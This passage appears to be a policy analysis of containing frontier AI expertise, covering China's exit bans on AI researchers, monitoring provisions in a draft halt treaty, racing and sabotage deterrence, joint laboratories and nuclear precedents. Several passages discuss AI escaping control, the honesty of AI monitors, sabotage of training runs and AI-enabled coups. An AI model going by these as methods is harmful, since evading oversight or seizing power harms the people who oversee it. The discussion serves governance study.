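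Under Article 3, border officers can question travellers about the purpose of a trip and demand documents and electronic data. They can refuse exit to anyone who gives a false answer. Under Article 6, officials must give a banned person written reasons and explain how to appeal, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. A ban based on "technological security" could easily fall under that exception, and the researcher might then learn of it only at the airport.

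The official English announcement, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), focused on safety warnings for tourists and omitted the technology ground. Warnings about 15 September still spread on Chinese social media, and a Beijing resident told the Globe and Mail that he had felt no panic until they filled his feeds, in an article republished by ChinaTechNews as *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). China's internet regulator responded that the measures targeted people involved in illegal cross-border activity and would not affect ordinary travellers, according to *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

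### What the press has reported about AI staff

Reports of the stricter controls on AI researchers come from anonymous sources who spoke to Bloomberg. The controls do not appear in Order No. 841. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported on 26 May that government agencies had begun to require leading AI professionals at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before any trip abroad if officials considered them strategically important. Reuters repeated the story in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) but could not immediately verify it.

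Two months earlier, according to press reports cited by CISTEC, the authorities had barred the chief executive of Manus from leaving China. Manus is a Singapore-based AI company with Chinese roots, and Meta had bought it for about $2 billion. In April the Chinese government ordered the companies to undo the sale.

Bloomberg reported on 28 September that spouses and children of some executives in AI and chip-making now also needed permission, even for short trips, and that officials planned to add more people to the list over time. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the report, adds that two of the sources said agencies had already told several specialists about the rule for relatives. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese summary, says that the rule was not a blanket ban on travel and that it was unclear whether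 it covered the families of everyone under restriction. 黃 also found no evidence that the Manus affair had directly caused the rule.

All these accounts go back to one news organisation, so being carried by many outlets doesn't make them more reliable. Some retellings are also stronger than the original. The Globe and Mail article said China had reportedly prevented senior engineers from travelling, whereas Bloomberg had reported only that they needed approval. Still, the reports are specific, agree with one another, and resemble what China has long done with executives of state-owned companies.

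If the reports of exit approvals are accurate, the approvals must have a legal basis other than Order No. 841, because Song and Guan find no general system of exit approval in it. Unpublished instructions from ministries are the most likely explanation. An engineer can read the order and try to comply with it, but she cannot check whether she is on a list of strategically important people.

### Whether the travel rules keep expertise in

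No one has published a measurement of how the 2026 rules have changed researchers' behaviour. The Carnegie Endowment's figures on where AI researchers work end in 2025, so they can serve as a baseline. But a rise by 2027 in the share working in China would be hard to interpret, because the share was already rising before the rules existed and such data do not distinguish researchers who want to stay from those who cannot leave.

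Bloomberg suggested that ambitious engineers might now have to decide early in their careers whether to stay in China or go abroad. If many chose to go, the travel controls would keep the current leaders of Chinese laboratories but lose some of the people who would have led them in ten years. ChinaTechNews quotes the Singapore analyst Li as saying that, with tighter borders, "What stops moving is the tacit layer." Containment aims to stop this unwritten know-how from spreading, but travel rules block lawful exchange as well as unlawful. They might deny a foreign covert project some Chinese recruits. They cannot hinder a covert project run by the Chinese government at home, and might even help it recruit, since engineers would have nowhere else to go.

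### Articles IX and X of the draft agreement

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. But Barnett's findings suggest that much research would fit below that limit. The treaty therefore also has to cover researchers, which it does in Articles IX and X.

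Under Article IX, each country would assign a domestic agency to stay in contact with researchers whose work comes close to the forbidden areas, tell them what is prohibited, and penalise those who break the rules. The agency would also run a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. A researcher who found a much better way of training models while doing permitted work could then report it without confessing to a crime, which gives honest people a reason to come forward.

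The international part of Article IX is more intrusive. Inspectors from the treaty's technical body would interview people who used to do the forbidden research or now work in related areas. They would track where these people are and who employs them, and station auditors in selected organisations. Employment records can show when someone no longer has a known job. If six specialists in large-scale training left different companies in the same spring and none appeared to have a new job, inspectors would have reason to ask questions. One such departure would mean very little, because people retire, have children or start companies they aren't ready to announce.

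Under Article X of the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, countries would share what their intelligence services find, whistleblowers would be protected, and inspectors could demand access to a suspicious site at short notice. Scher and colleagues admit that verification could leak sensitive information. They also admit that the agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", but think it creates less of that risk than unrestricted AI development does.

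### Tips, interviews and auditors

In his 2026 paper Scher sorts his 28 mechanisms into four groups and ranks them within each. The ranking is an informal judgement of costs and benefits, without scores, and he left out the least promising ideas entirely. These are the ones that deal most directly with people:

| Mechanism | Scher's ranking | Precedent he cites |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower channels, rewards and asylum | 1st of 8 for covert projects | Rewards from the US financial regulator, the SEC |
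| Interviews with researchers and officials | 4th of 8 | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Polygraphs and other lie detection | 7th of 8 | CIA and NSA staff |
| Sting operations | 8th of 8 | Drug and terrorism policing |
| Resident auditors | 2nd of 12 for declared organisations | US nuclear power plants since 1978 |
| Signed statements from several employees | 6th of 12 | US rules on company accounts |
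| Registration of research plans | 7th of 12 | Review of medical trials |
| Review before publication | 8th of 12 | Nuclear secrecy and patent law |

Whistleblower channels come first because they would be easy to set up and would intrude very little on anyone else. The SEC pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher calls this a direct model, but those rewards come from fines on companies. A secret government laboratory would pay no fine, so other states would have to fund the reward.

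He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. That offer is less useful to a researcher in Beijing if her husband and children now need permission to travel, as Bloomberg's sources say some families do. To make such offers work, countries would have to negotiate over exit controls, which the draft agreement's two leading members apply very differently.

A good tip can give inspectors a name and a place to check, but the absence of tips is much weaker evidence that there is nothing to find. The Soviet biological weapons programme had been running for years before Pasechnik, one of its scientists, defected.

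Scher thinks interviews would also be straightforward to introduce. Inspectors could compare what several members of a team say about the same months and check it against their records. He suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee her interview to prevent misconduct by the interviewers. That would protect her from foreign officials but could make her less frank, particularly if her government runs the project. UN inspectors met this difficulty in Iraq in 2002 and 2003, when many scientists would talk only with a witness or a tape recorder present. Some Western officials took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. Iraq turned out to have no active programmes, so the scientists' reluctance had shown only that they were afraid.

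Resident auditors can learn a lot about a declared organisation because they see who works on what and staff can talk to them in person. Scher ranks automated code review slightly higher for these organisations, because an AI system could read everything a company writes and pass on only the suspected violations. He has doubts about this as well, since inspectors would need to know that the review happened every time and that the reviewing system was competent and honest. Neither method gives inspectors information about undeclared laboratories.

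Registering research plans would mainly stop people from breaking the rules by accident. Anyone who later did unregistered work also could not plausibly claim a misunderstanding. But nobody can predict very well what research will lead to. Scher considers that signed statements require few resources but are ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

Taking the 28 together, he expects whistleblowers and intelligence work to be the best ways to find covert projects, but he is unsure how easy verification would be overall. If AI systems did most of the research, they would be harder to find than people, but monitoring them closely would raise fewer legal and moral objections.

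### Screening 50,000 people

Suppose inspectors screen 50,000 people with relevant skills (Scher considers a figure in the tens of thousands reasonable), and 100 of them are secretly working on an unauthorised project. Suppose also that the inspectors have a good test, which flags 90% of those involved and only 5% of everyone else.

| | Involved | Not involved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 2,495 | 2,585 |
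| Not flagged | 10 | 47,405 | 47,415 |

Only 90 of the 2,585 people flagged, or about 3.5%, are involved. The test is still useful, because that is 17 times the 0.2% rate among everyone tested. But investigators would have to clear 2,495 innocent people to find the 90. If each case took one investigator two weeks, investigating everyone flagged would take more than 100 investigator-years.

The error arises because innocent people outnumber the others by 499 to one, so even a low false-alarm rate flags many innocent people. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.18%.

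The US National Research Council made the same argument about lie detectors in its 2003 report *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*. Its committee imagined 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, and assumed a fairly accurate test. If the test were set to catch eight of the spies, it would also fail about 1,600 loyal employees, so only about one in 200 of those who failed would be a spy. If it were set to fail only about 40 loyal employees, it would catch just two of the spies. The committee concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on for screening staff. It was less negative about tests on a specific incident, which did much better than chance though far from perfectly.

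This is why Scher puts polygraphs near the bottom of his list and would use them only to prompt further investigation. It also helps explain why he puts tips and intelligence at the top. If a tip narrowed the search to 2,000 people, 80 of whom were involved, the same test would flag 72 people who were involved and 96 who were not, so about 43% of the flags would be correct.

### What the controls cost

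Officials who lack good leads may be tempted to target people by nationality or ethnicity. Suppose 40% of the 50,000 people with the expertise share some national background, and so do 60 of the 100 who are involved in unauthorised development. A person picked at random from that group would have a 0.3% chance of being involved, compared with 0.2% for the full 50,000, and targeting the group would put 19,940 innocent people under suspicion.

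In November 2018 the US Justice Department started its China Initiative to stop the theft of American technology, and it increasingly prosecuted academics for failing to disclose Chinese funding or posts. MIT Technology Review compiled a database of 77 of the initiative's cases in December 2021. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only 19 of the cases involved a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then, though some cases were still open. Several of the academic prosecutions failed. A judge acquitted the University of Tennessee engineer Anming Hu in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen of MIT the following January. The department ended the initiative in February 2022, saying that it had created a harmful perception of bias.

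Many more scientists changed their behaviour than were charged. Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 American academics of Chinese descent between December 2021 and March 2022. They found that 72% did not feel safe as researchers in the United States and 61% had thought about leaving. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% said they now avoided applying for them. Worried people may have been more likely to answer, and those who had thought about leaving may not have left. But the researchers also found that 75% more scientists of Chinese origin left the United States after the initiative began, and that most went to China. The pandemic and better jobs in China surely explain some of the increase.

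This trade-off is bad for containment, since people who avoid federal grants will probably avoid a federal AI programme too. Those who leave take their expertise with them, sometimes to countries where an agreement's restrictions would not apply.

The best-known expert lost in this way is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and advised the US military during the Second World War. In 1950 the US government withdrew his security clearance over alleged communist links, which he denied. When he tried to go to China, the government kept him in the United States for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. After it let him leave, he led China's missile programme. He no longer knew the latest American results, but he still knew how to build up a research organisation and train engineers.

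Controls also slow down legitimate work. Clearance rules shut out foreign staff, and government review of papers before publication delays safety research along with other research, unless someone can reliably tell the two apart.

Scher warns that governments could abuse some of his mechanisms to carry out political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of lawful research. A register of where tens of thousands of engineers live and work would help any government that wanted to pressure them. China's rules already allow officials to withhold the reasons for an exit ban, so a foreign inspector would find it hard to tell whether a ban had stopped a leak or punished a critic.

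### Does state employment make monitoring easier?

A government can watch its own staff much more closely than it can watch other people. Staff agree to background checks as a condition of the job, and their employer can decide which computers they use and whom they may consult. Colleagues also see them every day, and a colleague, rather than a screening test, raised the alarm about A. Q. Khan.

But monitoring of this kind reaches only the people who take the job. Suppose a public programme hires 3,000 of the 50,000 people in the example, and they are half as likely as the average person in the field to join an unauthorised project. Then only three of the 100 people involved would be among its staff:

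100 × (3,000 ÷ 50,000) × 0.5 = 3

Perfect monitoring of all 3,000 would find those three and miss the other 97. Clearances make this worse because they turn away applicants with debts, foreign relatives or a history of breaking rules. Some of these applicants are the people a covert project might approach, and they remain outside the programme after being refused.

Close monitoring of state employees makes more sense as a way to protect the programme's secrets than as a way to find covert projects. One insider at a leading laboratory can give away more than a hundred outsiders could work out, as Fuchs and Khan both showed. A programme that gathered the best methods in one place would need such monitoring even if it never uncovered a covert project.

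A government can keep track of researchers without employing them. Under Article IX, inspectors would monitor people at Google or DeepSeek much as they would those in a national laboratory, and auditors could be placed in either. But researchers who take public jobs consent to being monitored. Those who choose a well-paid post with known conditions have less reason to feel persecuted than those put on a monitoring list without being asked, and they may be more willing to report attempts to recruit them for a covert project.

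## Would a state programme restrain rival states or spur them on?

A government cannot hire a rival government's staff, so its AI programme can affect the rival's project only by changing what the rival decides to do. If one state raced to build advanced AI, its rivals would probably race too or sabotage its programme. A joint laboratory might persuade some states not to start their own projects, but it would also train their scientists. A halt would look the least threatening, though researchers could still move to countries that refused to join. Governments have not tried any of these approaches with frontier AI, so most of the evidence comes from nuclear history.

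### Racing and trust

Two governments can end up racing even if both would rather not. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) call the competition for superintelligence a trust dilemma, in which each side does best by holding back if the other does too. The table shows how one government might value the four outcomes. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
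|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 7 | 3 |

Let *p* be the probability this government assigns to its rival holding back. Holding back is then worth 10*p*, and racing is worth 7*p* + 3(1 − *p*), so holding back is better if *p* is above 0.5. If China put the chance of American restraint at 60%, it would hold back. A visible American crash programme that lowered that estimate to 40% would lead China to race.

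The result is different if a government would most like to race alone. If racing alone is worth 12 to it instead of 7, racing is better whatever the rival does, so a rival's programme doesn't provoke it into racing. Much of the disagreement about national projects is about which table describes China. History doesn't settle the question. Stalin turned a modest Soviet bomb project into a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima, but the project and his spies were already in place.

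### The case for an American project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made the best-known case for a national project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought AI could be doing AI research by about 2027, and that a lead of even a few months might then decide who dominated militarily. He also thought the companies' security was so weak that China would steal their methods and model weights unless the government stepped in. He therefore expected a government project by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred leading researchers moved to a secure site. He argued that a comfortable lead would give them time to make the systems safe.

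Aschenbrenner's project would bring together many of the same people as a containment programme, but mainly to protect their secrets from Chinese spies. He also proposed that the United States offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they gave up their own projects to build it. That offer is attractive only if the American lead is large, and that lead may now be as short as 90 days.

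The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, took up the idea that November. The first recommendation in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. They wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. Neither measure involves the government hiring researchers. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to move first and that the work would have to be done through contracts with AI companies.

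The commission's evidence that China was racing towards AGI drew criticism at once. A journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter called it "threadbare". If China wasn't racing in 2024, a public American decision to race would have given it a good reason to start.

Congress has not created the programme. The Stargate data-centre venture, which President Trump announced in January 2025, is private. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a committee to study AGI, not to build it. The Genesis Mission funds scientific applications of AI, yet a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu introduced it as the Manhattan Project of the AI era. Radio Free Asia (2026) reported that the AI proposals in the commission's latest report instead concern security checks on Chinese open-weight models and limits on chip exports.

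### Why two MIRI researchers reject it

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a US national project with three alternatives. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their preferred course is to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and later to use it. The other two are light regulation, much as now, and a world in which states hold one another back by threatening sabotage. They rate each for four kinds of catastrophe:

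| Scenario | Loss of control of AI | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Lock-in means that bad conditions become permanent, for example under a stable world dictatorship.

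Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse as low under a national project because it could apply safeguards centrally and limit the spread of dangerous capabilities. They therefore accept much of what containment promises, but they reject the project because of the other three risks. To succeed, the project would have to keep its lead, keep its capabilities from terrorists, avoid war, get past any limits in hardware or software, avoid building AI that escapes control, turn its lead into a decisive advantage, and avoid a power grab at home. If each had an independent 90% chance of success, the chance of achieving all seven would be about 48%.

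The ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgements, and their institute campaigns for a halt, so it is no surprise that the halt comes out best. The low risk ratings for a halt also assume that states manage to carry it out, which Barnett and Scher admit would be difficult. But their high rating for the risk of war doesn't depend on MIRI's views about AI escaping control. People who share the commission's belief that AGI would bring decisive power have just as much reason to expect China to resist an American monopoly on it.

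### How mutual sabotage is supposed to work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, take that reasoning furthest. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They picture the American project as a compound in the desert, easy to see by satellite and staffed by top researchers, many of them necessarily Chinese nationals. Their argument goes as follows:

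1. China would see the project as a threat to its survival whether it went badly or well. If the Americans lost control of a superintelligence, everyone would be in danger. If they kept control, they could dominate China.
2. China could find out how far they had got. Spies might need only one unknown flaw in the researchers' phones or messaging software.
3. China could disrupt the work. It might begin by stealing model weights, corrupting a training run or making chips fail more often. It could go on to open cyberattacks on cooling and power systems, and then to missiles or threats against targets unconnected with AI.
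4. The United States could not protect the project. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build, raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and remain open to hackers and disloyal staff.
5. Each government knows all this, so neither makes a serious bid for monopoly, and both have a reason to accept inspections.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes relations between the AI powers. To keep it stable, they propose that governments agree on an escalation ladder, build data centres far from cities, and find ways to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers.

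The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than the name suggests. Mutual assured destruction threatens punishment after an attack. MAIM mostly threatens to make a project fail, which works only if the other side believes the sabotage will succeed. Suppose a government values superintelligence at *V*, expects a sabotaged project to cost it *C*, and thinks sabotage has a chance *q* of working. It will stay out of the race only if

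*q* > *V* ÷ (*V* + *C*)

If the prize is worth five times the loss from failure (*C*), sabotage has to work more than 83% of the time to deter a rival. The more decisive superintelligence looks, the closer that threshold gets to 100%. Threatening a wider war would raise *C* and lower the threshold, but it would also make a wider war more likely.

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND doubt that sabotage would be so easy or the outcome stable. Arnold (2025) identifies the difficulty of observing rivals' progress as another problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. A state that misses a secret advance will act too late, and one that wrongly believes a rival has made one may attack for nothing. Gibbons (2026) looks beyond MAIM in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, arguing that nuclear analogies in general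 are misdirecting AI policy.

Barnett and Scher raise the most important objection for containment, which is that MAIM requires a project's security to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for foreign governments to see in and interfere. A state programme that kept all its knowledge inside would remove the visibility that the stand-off depends on. Rival states would have to guess what its several hundred experts were doing, and would have good reason to assume the worst.

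Sabotage may also be hard to recognise. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, which helps a saboteur avoid detection. But a government that cannot tell sabotage from a software bug may not be deterred by it, or may retaliate for a bug. The United States and China took a small step towards handling such cases in September 2026, when they agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The American name for the talks overstates their scope, since "super intelligence" is President Trump's term for AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Neither government promised to limit its own development.

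### Sharing one laboratory

A rival state has less to fear from an AI project if its own scientists work on it. The most ambitious plan of this kind is the Multinational AGI Consortium, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023. It would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would fund it, share its benefits and enforce a moratorium on advanced AI development elsewhere, but companies could still build narrow AI systems. Hausenloy and colleagues do not settle how governments could be persuaded to agree.

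Calls for a "CERN for AI" are usually much more modest. Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954, partly to stop physicists from leaving for America. In February 2025 the European Commission used the comparison for a €20 billion fund to build very large AI computing centres in Europe. The centres would give European researchers chips they now lack, and perhaps a reason to stay, but would not stop anyone from developing AI elsewhere.

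CERN is also a strange model for containment. Its convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. Most of the physicists who use it work for universities in their own countries and return there. A laboratory meant to contain knowledge would have to withhold its results and restrict researchers from leaving.

A state that is far behind has more reason to give up its own project and join. A country with few chips and no leading company would gain a great deal from membership, while the United States would give up its lead and China would give up its chance of taking it. Smaller states, whose independent projects matter least, might therefore sign first.

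The nearest nuclear precedent for a joint AI laboratory is the plan that the American financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in 1946. It proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous nuclear activity. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The plan failed because the Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, refused to stop where it was while the Americans kept theirs. A joint AI laboratory that began after one country had pulled ahead would meet the same suspicion, so it would be easier to found one while nobody was sure who would win.

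Members of a joint AI laboratory could also cheat by using what their scientists learn there in covert projects. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who led Iraq's secret effort to enrich uranium in the 1980s, had earlier worked as a physicist at CERN. CERN did no weapons research and did nothing wrong by employing him, but the daily work at a joint AI laboratory would give scientists exactly the knowledge needed for a covert project.

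### What Atoms for Peace taught

Governments have already tried sharing a dangerous technology in return for restraint. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed what became Atoms for Peace, under which the United States helped other countries use nuclear energy if they promised not to use that help to make weapons. The United States released technical papers, supplied research reactors and trained foreign scientists. The proposal also led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957.

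Some of the help was used to make bombs. Canada gave India a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India used plutonium from that reactor in its 1974 nuclear test. By then, American nuclear facilities had trained more than a thousand Indian scientists and engineers. The United States also gave Iran its first research reactor, which started up in 1967. In the 1970s, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained several dozen Iranian nuclear engineers. Some of them later worked on Iran's nuclear programme, which American governments spent decades trying to stop.

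Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced a military threat. Brown and Kaplow (2014) found a similar pattern for International Atomic Energy Agency aid related to producing nuclear fuel. States that already wanted a bomb had more reason to ask for help, so the help may not have caused all of these weapons programmes.

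Miller (2017), however, found that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. He argued that power plants attract foreign attention and make a country vulnerable to sanctions, because suppliers can cut off fuel and parts. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than American officials feared in the 1960s. Atoms for Peace seems to have spread the ability to build a bomb while giving suppliers some influence over whether countries built one.

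It matters what an AI laboratory gives its members. A government can stop delivering fuel, and a coalition can cut off access to its data centres, but nobody can take back what a visiting engineer learned in three years. Members could use a hosted model to speed up their drug research without seeing how to train one. This arrangement is closer to the draft halt agreement described in MIRI's *Summary* than to a CERN, since the agreement would permit uses of AI in medicine and industry while restricting the research behind more capable systems. However, the states most tempted to start their own projects might not be satisfied with a service that Washington or Beijing could switch off.

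### Researchers who leave during a halt

Under a halt, a public programme would not be pursuing superintelligence, so rivals need not fear that it will get there first. They may still worry about its staff, because a government that keeps 1,000 former frontier researchers together on safety or verification work could return them to frontier research within days of leaving the agreement. Inspectors would have to be able to check what those researchers did, or other members would see the programme as a way to keep a frontier team in reserve.

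States that never joined are a bigger problem. In a post on such countries, MIRI warns that researchers may move to places where the restrictions do not apply. So few people can advance frontier AI that even a handful of arrivals could greatly strengthen a programme abroad. In another post, a MIRI researcher guesses that if the top 500 researchers stopped work, progress in frontier algorithms might fall to about a third of its present rate (MIRI calls these "uncertain gut estimates"). Those researchers would therefore be very valuable to any programme that hired them.

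The draft agreement's main remedy is for members to forbid their citizens and companies to fund, host, teach, equip or otherwise assist banned research anywhere in the world. A researcher who moved to a country outside the agreement would risk arrest whenever she left it, and governments would discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to such countries. The coalition would also pay for former AI developers to move into safer research. MIRI cites the Moscow centre that employed Soviet weapons scientists as a precedent for this.

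MIRI's suggestion of funded posts for researchers is the closest that anyone in the AI debate has come to proposing containment through employment, but it is a single sentence with no budget or other figures. MIRI argues that the posts would make researchers more expensive for rogue states to hire. They would, but only slightly. If the coalition paid 500 people $500,000 a year each, it would spend $250 million a year. A hostile state that wanted 50 of them would have to raise its offers by at most $500,000 a year each, or $25 million in total, because it would pay only the people it hired, while the coalition would have to pay everyone who might leave.

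The threat of arrest probably does more. Access to chips would also limit what the emigrants could achieve. A coalition that included the United States, China, Taiwan and the Netherlands would control nearly the whole supply chain for advanced chips. But one MIRI researcher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring even inside member states. Repeating DeepSeek-V3 and its experiments would take 1,000 chips for a year, so the low figure is enough for ten such efforts at once.

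A reader of that post asked what would stop a Latin American drug cartel from hiring defectors and running its own project. The researcher answered that the know-how was hard to acquire, that few people had it, and that social pressure and the methods governments use against terrorist recruitment would keep most of them from joining. That seems right for a cartel, but a state that could offer citizenship, a legal career and a patriotic reason to join would recruit them much more easily.

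### The killing of Iran's nuclear scientists

Killing is a harsher way to deter experts than arrest. Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers in Tehran killed four scientists and engineers with links to Iran's nuclear programme, most of them with bombs. Iran blamed Israel, which did not admit responsibility. In November 2020 attackers used a remote-controlled machine gun to kill Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's weapons research before 2003. During the war of June 2025 Israel openly killed many more, at least 14 according to Joshua Zarka, its ambassador to France. Strikes on their homes also killed relatives and neighbours.

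The early killings did not visibly slow Iran's uranium enrichment. The country had installed about 8,600 centrifuges by early 2010 and about 19,000 by late 2013. Fereydoon Abbasi, who survived a bomb in November 2010, became head of Iran's atomic energy organisation three months later. After Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament quickly passed a law requiring enrichment to 20%, a big step towards weapons grade, and Iran began doing so in January 2021.

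These figures are weak evidence about bomb design, the speciality of several of the dead. Outsiders could not tell whether that work had stopped, slowed or never resumed after 2003. The killings may also have deterred younger physicists from it, but nobody has measured this effect.

Zarka told the Associated Press that losing the whole group in the 2025 killings had set the programme back by quite a number of years, though he had an obvious interest in calling the operation a success. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat who worked on nonproliferation, thought that blueprints would survive and the next generation of doctoral students would work things out. Israel and the United States also bombed the enrichment plants the same month, so any delay since then has several causes.

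Abbasi worked for another 15 years before he was among those killed in June 2025. If killing experts rarely stops a state that can train new ones, it would be even less effective in AI, which has thousands of specialists compared with the few dozen in Iran's nuclear programme. It would also give governments a reason to hide their researchers' identities. Hendrycks and colleagues' example of an escalation ladder includes attacks on data centres and power plants but none aimed at researchers, although a missile that hit a data centre would kill the people inside. A government that gathered its experts at one known site would make both the researchers and the facilities easier to attack.

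### One project, fewer checks

A single project would give a country's own citizens, as well as foreign governments, something to fear. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to help them seize power, and that advanced AI could replace those who refused. A head of government with sole control of the best systems would then face few obstacles. If several developers were competing, no one leader would have this advantage, and employees who objected to an order could take their skills and warnings to another company.

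Supporters of a single project reply that fewer projects are easier to secure. Suppose that each of five companies has a 10% chance a year of losing its model weights to a spy. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

against 10% for a single project with equally good security. Government guards and clearances might reduce it further. Hadshar and Davidson (2024), in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, accept that there would be less to defend but note that one project would be a much bigger prize, and foreign intelligence services would concentrate on it. If that raised its risk from 10% to 41%, the advantage would be gone, and the thief would get everybody's best methods together. They conclude, tentatively, that centralising would be a mistake, mainly because of the concentration of power.

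Splitting control of a project could answer part of the objection. A joint laboratory whose members each had to approve major decisions would be harder for one leader to capture, as long as no member could seize the building and the chips. Congress or the courts could oversee a national project, but they would need advice from people who understood it and did not work for it. Containment would make such people scarcer, because a government that hired enough people to deprive a covert project of talent would leave only about 200 of the leading companies' technical staff to serve as independent reviewers.
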